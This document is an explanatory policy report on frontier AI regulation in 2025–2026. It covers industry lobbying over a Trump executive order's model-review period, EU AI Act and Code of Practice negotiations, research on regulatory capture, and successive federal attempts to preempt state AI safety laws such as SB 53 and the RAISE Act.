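A source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* said that Trump hates regulation, and the remark about missing chief executives comes from Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). Semafor reports that Musk and the others succeeded by appealing to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and on the vice-president's staff.

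Musk's denial and some of the anonymous accounts could both be true. Axios' sources say only that he, Zuckerberg and Sacks each spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Trump decided in that same period, so a call on Thursday morning could have come just after the decision. The evidence against Musk and Zuckerberg is partial at best, because the sources are unnamed and Musk's denial is on the record.

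The case that Sacks made a difference is much stronger. The officials who blamed him had a reason to blame an outsider, since their project had just collapsed. But Trump said publicly that the order might make the United States lose its lead over China, and Politico says Sacks had made the same argument to him. The text also changed in the way Sacks wanted. In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), he said he had taken part in discussions of the order, and that 30 days would let companies comply without delaying their releases.

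The review period shrank by two-thirds while almost everything else in the order stayed the same. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the shelved and signed texts nearly identical. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies only one other notable difference, a formal role for the commerce secretary. Agencies had been fighting over who would run the tests, and Trump was already inclined to distrust regulation. Those explanations might account for a postponement, but they don't explain why the review period was the main thing that changed.

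WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Trump dropped the May version after AI companies and Sacks warned that a 90-day review period was too burdensome, and approved the June version once he felt that enough of the industry accepted 30 days. This is strong evidence that lobbying delayed the order by 12 days and shortened the review period. Some companies wanted the period cut by 76 days, to 14, and they got 60 of those days, or nearly four-fifths.

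Sacks's supporters credit him with more than the May calls achieved. A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) says that Sacks and another official pushed for the clause ruling out mandatory licensing, and that Sacks secured a voluntary framework. The May draft already contained both, with the clause in identical wording, so cancelling the ceremony didn't produce them, though Sacks may have won them earlier.

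Sacks also described an agreement that officials would apply the order only to models with a big jump in hacking ability, not to every minor update. The order contains nothing that specific. The agreement could matter more than the 60 days if officials follow it, but outsiders can't check whether they do while the framework is secret.

The industry was divided. WIRED reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration it couldn't put off an order forever. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, revived the order with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for compulsory testing but did not get it. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works at BGR, concluded that Sacks may have won a battle over timing but "lost the war".

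Whether the shorter period makes the public less safe depends on how long officials and partners need to find and repair software flaws. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, acknowledge that 90 days is a real drawback in a fast-moving race and doubt that the government's testers could have kept up. One policy expert they cite counted six model releases in three months. Still, under the May draft, a company that needed only 30 days of review could have left after 30, because the arrangement was voluntary and 90 days was the maximum. The cut removed time that officials might have wanted for the most dangerous models.

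### Brussels

Companies and governments lobbied over general-purpose models before the EU finished the AI Act. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) reports that President Macron openly sought exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral, while large American technology companies lobbied both publicly and covertly. In interviews with Wei and colleagues, two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French digital minister who joined Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. Mistral's side got only part of what it wanted, because the Act's open-source exemption does not cover systemic-risk models.

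Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, obtained internal documents from this period. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) quotes the group's conclusion that technology companies "reduced safety obligations" and won exceptions for some of their main products. Wei and colleagues cite the group's finding that 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior Commission figures in 2023 were with industry. Access alone is weak evidence that lobbying weakened the law. The documents are better evidence, but they cover the negotiation of the Act, not what happened later to the Code of Practice or the Omnibus.

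Birhane and colleagues say that the drafters weakened the Code at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. The public drafts give some support for this. The third draft, in March 2025, moved risks to fundamental rights out of the list that every signatory had to assess. The final Code requires specific work on four dangers (weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and lets each company decide whether other risks are serious enough to count.

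*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the Code and that companies have considerable discretion in applying it. Corporate Europe Observatory complained in 2025 that model developers had special workshops with the drafters while campaign groups had far fewer chances to speak.

Yet the evidence that lobbying weakened the Code is partial. The companies lost some important arguments. The final Code still calls for outside evaluators, and Meta disliked the result enough to refuse to sign. The drafters, who were independent academics, may also have narrowed the list of risks because they thought the Code had become unmanageable.

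Lobbying's effect on the Omnibus is easier to test, because companies put their request in writing. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend the Act's main duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models for two years. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause. In November the Commission used the Omnibus to propose a pause, but only for high-risk systems.

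| What the companies wanted to delay | Delay requested | Delay they got |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 24 months | 16 months |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | Not singled out in the request | 12 months |
| General-purpose models | 24 months | None |

The Commission's stated reason, that technical standards weren't ready, was true. The European standards bodies had missed their deadline, and companies would have struggled to prove that they met standards that hadn't been written yet. Pressure from Washington may also have contributed. Birhane and colleagues refer to reports that the Commission "uncritically adopted" the industry's call to simplify the Act, but if it had, it would presumably have delayed the rules for general-purpose models too.

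The evidence that lobbying influenced the rules is partial for high-risk systems. It is weak for frontier models, because the companies asked for a delay and didn't get it. Meta benefits from the Commission losing the power to make the Code binding, but that doesn't show that Meta asked for the change.

### What researchers have found about regulatory capture

Research on capture in AI policy is new and covers methods of influence more than results. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in early 2024, before the fight over SB 1047 peaked. The experts most often named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions politicians discuss (15 interviews), followed by direct advocacy (13) and influence over academic research (10). Only four thought donations were already an important channel, a finding that the super PACs have since made out of date.

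Most of the experts did not believe that industry had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to shut out competitors, the danger that Sacks and Andreessen talk about most. One dismissed the idea that regulation would create a barrier to entry, because a training run already costs billions. The researchers excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the interviews lean towards outside observers of the industry.

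Birhane and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "playing victim", and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, but they say that they don't measure how much capture occurs. Several of the mechanisms are ways of arguing, and an executive who calls a rule unfair hasn't necessarily changed it. The coding also involved a lot of judgement. When two researchers first read each article separately, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion.

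Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 substantial written comments, which anyone can send to American federal agencies, on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. Comments from businesses cited less evidence than others of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should have contained more of it than other people's, so the study offers little support for the idea that industry captures policy through comments alone.

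Public comments may be the wrong place to look for lobbying's influence. The study measured what people sent to officials, not what officials did with it, and companies with better access have less need to write. Trump's order of June 2026 required no public comment period. The important arguments over it took place in phone calls and a White House meeting, and outsiders could check what those arguments changed only because a draft leaked.

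## Can Washington override the state laws?

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. One clause in an Act of Congress could undo SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law together, sparing lobbyists from fighting state laws one at a time, as they had to in California and New York. President Trump and Republican leaders in Congress have sought such a clause, or a substitute for it, since 2025. As of early December 2026 they had secured neither, and all three state laws still stood.

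### How preemption works

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but overriding a state law requires a federal one. Congress can pass a law, or an agency can make a rule under a power Congress has given it. The president can't cancel a state statute with an executive order alone, because such an order only directs the federal government's own staff.

Congress can expressly preempt state law by stating in a statute which state laws it overrides. Courts can also find implied preemption when it is impossible to obey both laws, when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose, or when Congress has regulated a subject so fully that it left no room for the states. An implied preemption challenge to SB 53 would be weak, because no federal statute governs frontier models and a developer can easily publish a safety framework in California while taking part in the voluntary federal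 review.

A federal law can act as a ceiling or a floor. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. Under a ceiling, developers would have 15 days everywhere. Under a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but developers in a state that allowed 30 days would still have to report within 15.

Opponents of a state law can also sue without relying on a federal statute, by arguing that the law burdens interstate trade so heavily that it violates the Constitution's commerce clause. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the cost fell on farmers in other states.

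### Two defeats in 2025

The first and broadest attempt came from House Republicans, who put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending bill, with no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among the opponents.

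The vote makes opposition to the moratorium look more complete than it was. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chairs the House's AI task force, later played it down as a "messaging amendment" that he had never expected to get out of committee. He explains in MeriTalk's *Obernolte* that any substantive AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate and therefore support from both parties.

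The moratorium was part of a budget bill, which, unlike most bills, the Senate could pass with a simple majority. Republicans held 53 seats, so they could have kept the moratorium without any Democratic votes if they had agreed among themselves.

A second attempt that November also failed. Trump called on Republicans to put a ban on state AI rules into the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass, or to pass the ban separately. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said they were considering it, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Public Citizen objected that the plan would strip power from the states without putting any federal protection in its place.

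### Executive Order 14365

After two attempts to override state AI laws failed in Congress, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some of their money from BEAD, a federal programme for extending broadband, but only the share that doesn't go on building networks.

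The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has contested each of the administration's moves against state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's head, Alan Butler, as saying that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right, but the order doesn't strictly claim to eliminate any. It relies on lawsuits and threats to withhold federal grants, and a state without the money to fight in court or replace the grants might give in before a judge rules. The threat to withhold grants has a legal weakness, because Congress sets the conditions on them and a president probably can't add one that the broadband law doesn't contain.

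The administration also used political pressure, which required no legal theory. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill unfixable. HB 286, a transparency bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia, had the same compute and revenue thresholds and 15-day reporting deadline as SB 53. It had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter may have done more to stop a frontier AI law than the order's task force has.

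On 20 March the White House published the plan David Sacks was promoting, in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* reported that House Republican leaders planned to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills that might attract Democratic votes. Congress did not pass that either.

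### Colorado gives way before a ruling

The administration's first real legal target was Colorado's AI Act, the 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems. xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it removed many of the original act's safety and testing requirements.

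The lawsuits may have sped up Colorado's decision to replace its act, but they were not the only reason for it. Polis had voiced reservations when he signed the act in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it once while they argued over how to change it. Because Colorado replaced the act, the federal government lost its chance of an early ruling on whether a state may regulate AI in this way. A federal victory would have been of limited use against SB 53, since Colorado's act did not deal with catastrophic risk.

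The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took up a similar argument on 1 July, when it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. According to the proposal, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had replaced that law seven weeks before the vote.

EPIC told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement is a poor way to preempt it, because it explains how an agency reads the law but doesn't have the force of a rule. The case for preemption also fits the frontier laws badly. The FTC's main consumer power is over unfair and deceptive conduct, and SB 53 itself forbids developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, so it's hard to see how the two conflict.

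### The June draft: a three-year freeze

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, but it also included federal safety rules, which the earlier moratorium had lacked.

The draft would have required companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 15 days and submit to outside audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) also reports a 24-hour deadline for incidents posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the draft would also have given CAISI a basis in statute and $100 million a year.

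Accounts differ on what the draft would have done to existing frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override them. Trahan's office said that the laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". It said the draft would also reach California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of SB 942, on watermarks for AI content. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) gives the same account. The sponsor's office is the better authority. AB 2013 was already law, so by the office's account the freeze covered existing laws as well as new ones.

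The software trade groups BSA and ITI supported the draft. The AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, criticised the preemption clause, as did Public Citizen and the digital rights group Public Knowledge. Ted Lieu and the other chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The 203 state legislators who wrote against the draft that month feared the technology industry would use the clause to challenge many more state laws in court than the draft's sponsors intended.

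### The July bill: narrower, but permanent

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills, partly because a single bill would have had to go through as many as eight House committees. They introduced the part on frontier models on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

Its preemption clause, Section 9(b), covers three areas, all limited to catastrophic risk:

- what developers must disclose about their models and precautions
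- audits and other checks by outsiders
- incident reports to governments

In these areas no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. Four savings clauses would still let states apply general laws that don't single out AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect children, and set rules for the AI that their own agencies buy. The last of these might let California require safety frameworks from companies that want state contracts.

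AB 2013 would probably survive this version of the federal bill, because the training-data summaries it requires have little to do with catastrophic risk. The narrower scope persuaded Public Knowledge to back the federal bill, according to a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

But Section 9 has no expiry date. At a debate in December, Fiefia was still objecting to a three-year freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The July bill is in one way worse from his point of view, because Congress would have to pass another law to end its restrictions.

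The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean only state duties created after the federal law, in which case SB 53 would survive and Fiefia's bill would not. It could also mean any duty beyond those in federal law, whenever a state created it. The sponsors evidently intended to reach existing laws, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. But a judge would start with the bill's text, and companies and states would probably spend a long time in court over what "new" means.

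If the sponsors' reading prevailed, SB 53 would lose its requirements for safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. Its whistleblower protections would probably remain, because the three areas concern what developers disclose, not how they treat employees who disclose information. The RAISE Act, which has no whistleblower section, would lose its main duties and most likely its registration requirement, since the clause also covers registration as a condition of developing or releasing a model.

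### What the states would get in exchange

The federal rules would be tougher in several ways than the state rules they replaced. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. California decided that SB 53 didn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face, but a similar break-in would probably have to be reported under the federal definition.

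The bill's top tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation to judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The standard is vague, but the Illinois audits have no comparable one.

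Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, so a company that broke the rules for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. State attorneys general who opted in could sue for these fines themselves.

The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. Renewals would require new findings, and a final order could be challenged in court. No other federal official could use a different legal power to restrict a model on those grounds. This rule might have stopped the government from using export controls on Anthropic's models, as it did in June, though officials could have argued that they were concerned about foreign access, not imminent catastrophe.

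The exchange would still leave gaps, which two imaginary companies can show. Both have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations:

| Company | Must it publish a safety framework under SB 53? | Under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million in yearly revenue, $700 million spent on AI in three years | Yes | No, because it has spent less than $1 billion |
| $100 million in yearly revenue, $3 billion spent on AI in three years | No, because its revenue is below $500 million | Yes |

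The federal bill is right to cover the second company, a well-funded laboratory with few sales that the state laws miss. But neither federal nor state law would require a framework from the first company, because the bill doesn't cover it and Section 9 would forbid California to ask it for one. Commerce officials could raise the federal thresholds but not lower them, so they couldn't extend the bill to cover it.

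Section 9 has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have at least a year to publish their first federal frameworks. During that time, the largest companies might have no enforceable duty under state or federal law to publish or follow a framework.

### The November version: a floor

On 19 November, two weeks after the Democrats won Congress, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would make federal law a minimum standard for the states instead of a maximum. It would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that she had not released the full text.

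| Version | Effect on SB 53 | Effect on the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Its duties on developing models give way for three years | The same, with 15 days to report most incidents in place of 72 hours |
| July bill, on the sponsors' reading | Loses frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports; probably keeps whistleblower protection | Loses the same duties and probably registration |
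| November floor | Keeps whatever is stricter than federal law | Keeps whatever is stricter, perhaps including the 72-hour deadline |

Someone would have to decide what counts as "more protective". The sensible method is to compare the laws duty by duty, so that New York could keep a shorter deadline even if the federal definition of an incident was broader than its own. If a court compared whole laws instead, it might find the federal bill more protective because of its audits and strike out all of New York's law, including the deadline. Trahan could prevent this by adding a sentence to the final text.

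A federal floor would displace very little state law, so it would do little to give the industry the single national rulebook it wants. A developer that obeys a strict federal rule will usually satisfy a weaker state rule anyway. Only stricter state rules require extra work, and a floor would leave those in place. It would mainly benefit people in the 47 states without a frontier law.

### Who wanted preemption, and why it kept failing

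Trump and the House Republican leadership pushed hardest in public for preemption. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported the moratorium, and Leading the Future campaigned for a national framework. Trade associations did much of the routine work. One of them, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimated that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal budget through 2035.

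About $561 billion of that, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that the association's economist expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on his own assumptions, and it's a poor argument against SB 53, which puts no duties on businesses that adopt AI. The CCIA also fights individual state bills, with mixed success. In May 2026, it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

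Three things seem to have defeated preemption in a Republican-controlled Congress. The most important was disagreement among Republicans. Many Republican state politicians wanted to keep their own powers, especially over children's safety, and a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Second, party leaders couldn't replace the missing votes with Democratic ones, because in 2025 they offered Democrats no federal protection in return. Third, when Obernolte did offer some, Congress didn't have enough time. In September he was still hoping for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

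His bill also divided supporters of preemption. The CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising it in July. Companies that had hoped for light federal rules in place of state ones may not have wanted daily fines and licensed inspectors.

### What the new Congress changes

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). With control of both chambers, they will decide which bills reach a vote, so another moratorium has almost no chance. Trahan may go ahead with her floor version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her revision would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI to build better AI.

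Democrats would still need Republican votes to pass the bill, because they are four short of 60 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed it, they would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate to override him. He has asked for a national standard that eases the burden on companies, and a floor would add to that burden.

A compromise might look like the July bill, with strict federal duties and a ceiling on state laws covering the same subjects. But Democrats have less reason to accept a ceiling than they did in July. If Congress does nothing, the state laws stay in force, and Democrats will have full control of six more state governments that could pass their own laws. The companies are in the weaker position because they need an Act of Congress to change anything.

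None of the three speakers at the December debate predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Butler didn't expect a bill to be signed by then, while the CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, expected some movement but doubted it would cover much. Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in Utah's next session, this time as a state senator. The Justice Department's task force can keep suing states in the meantime, whoever controls Congress.
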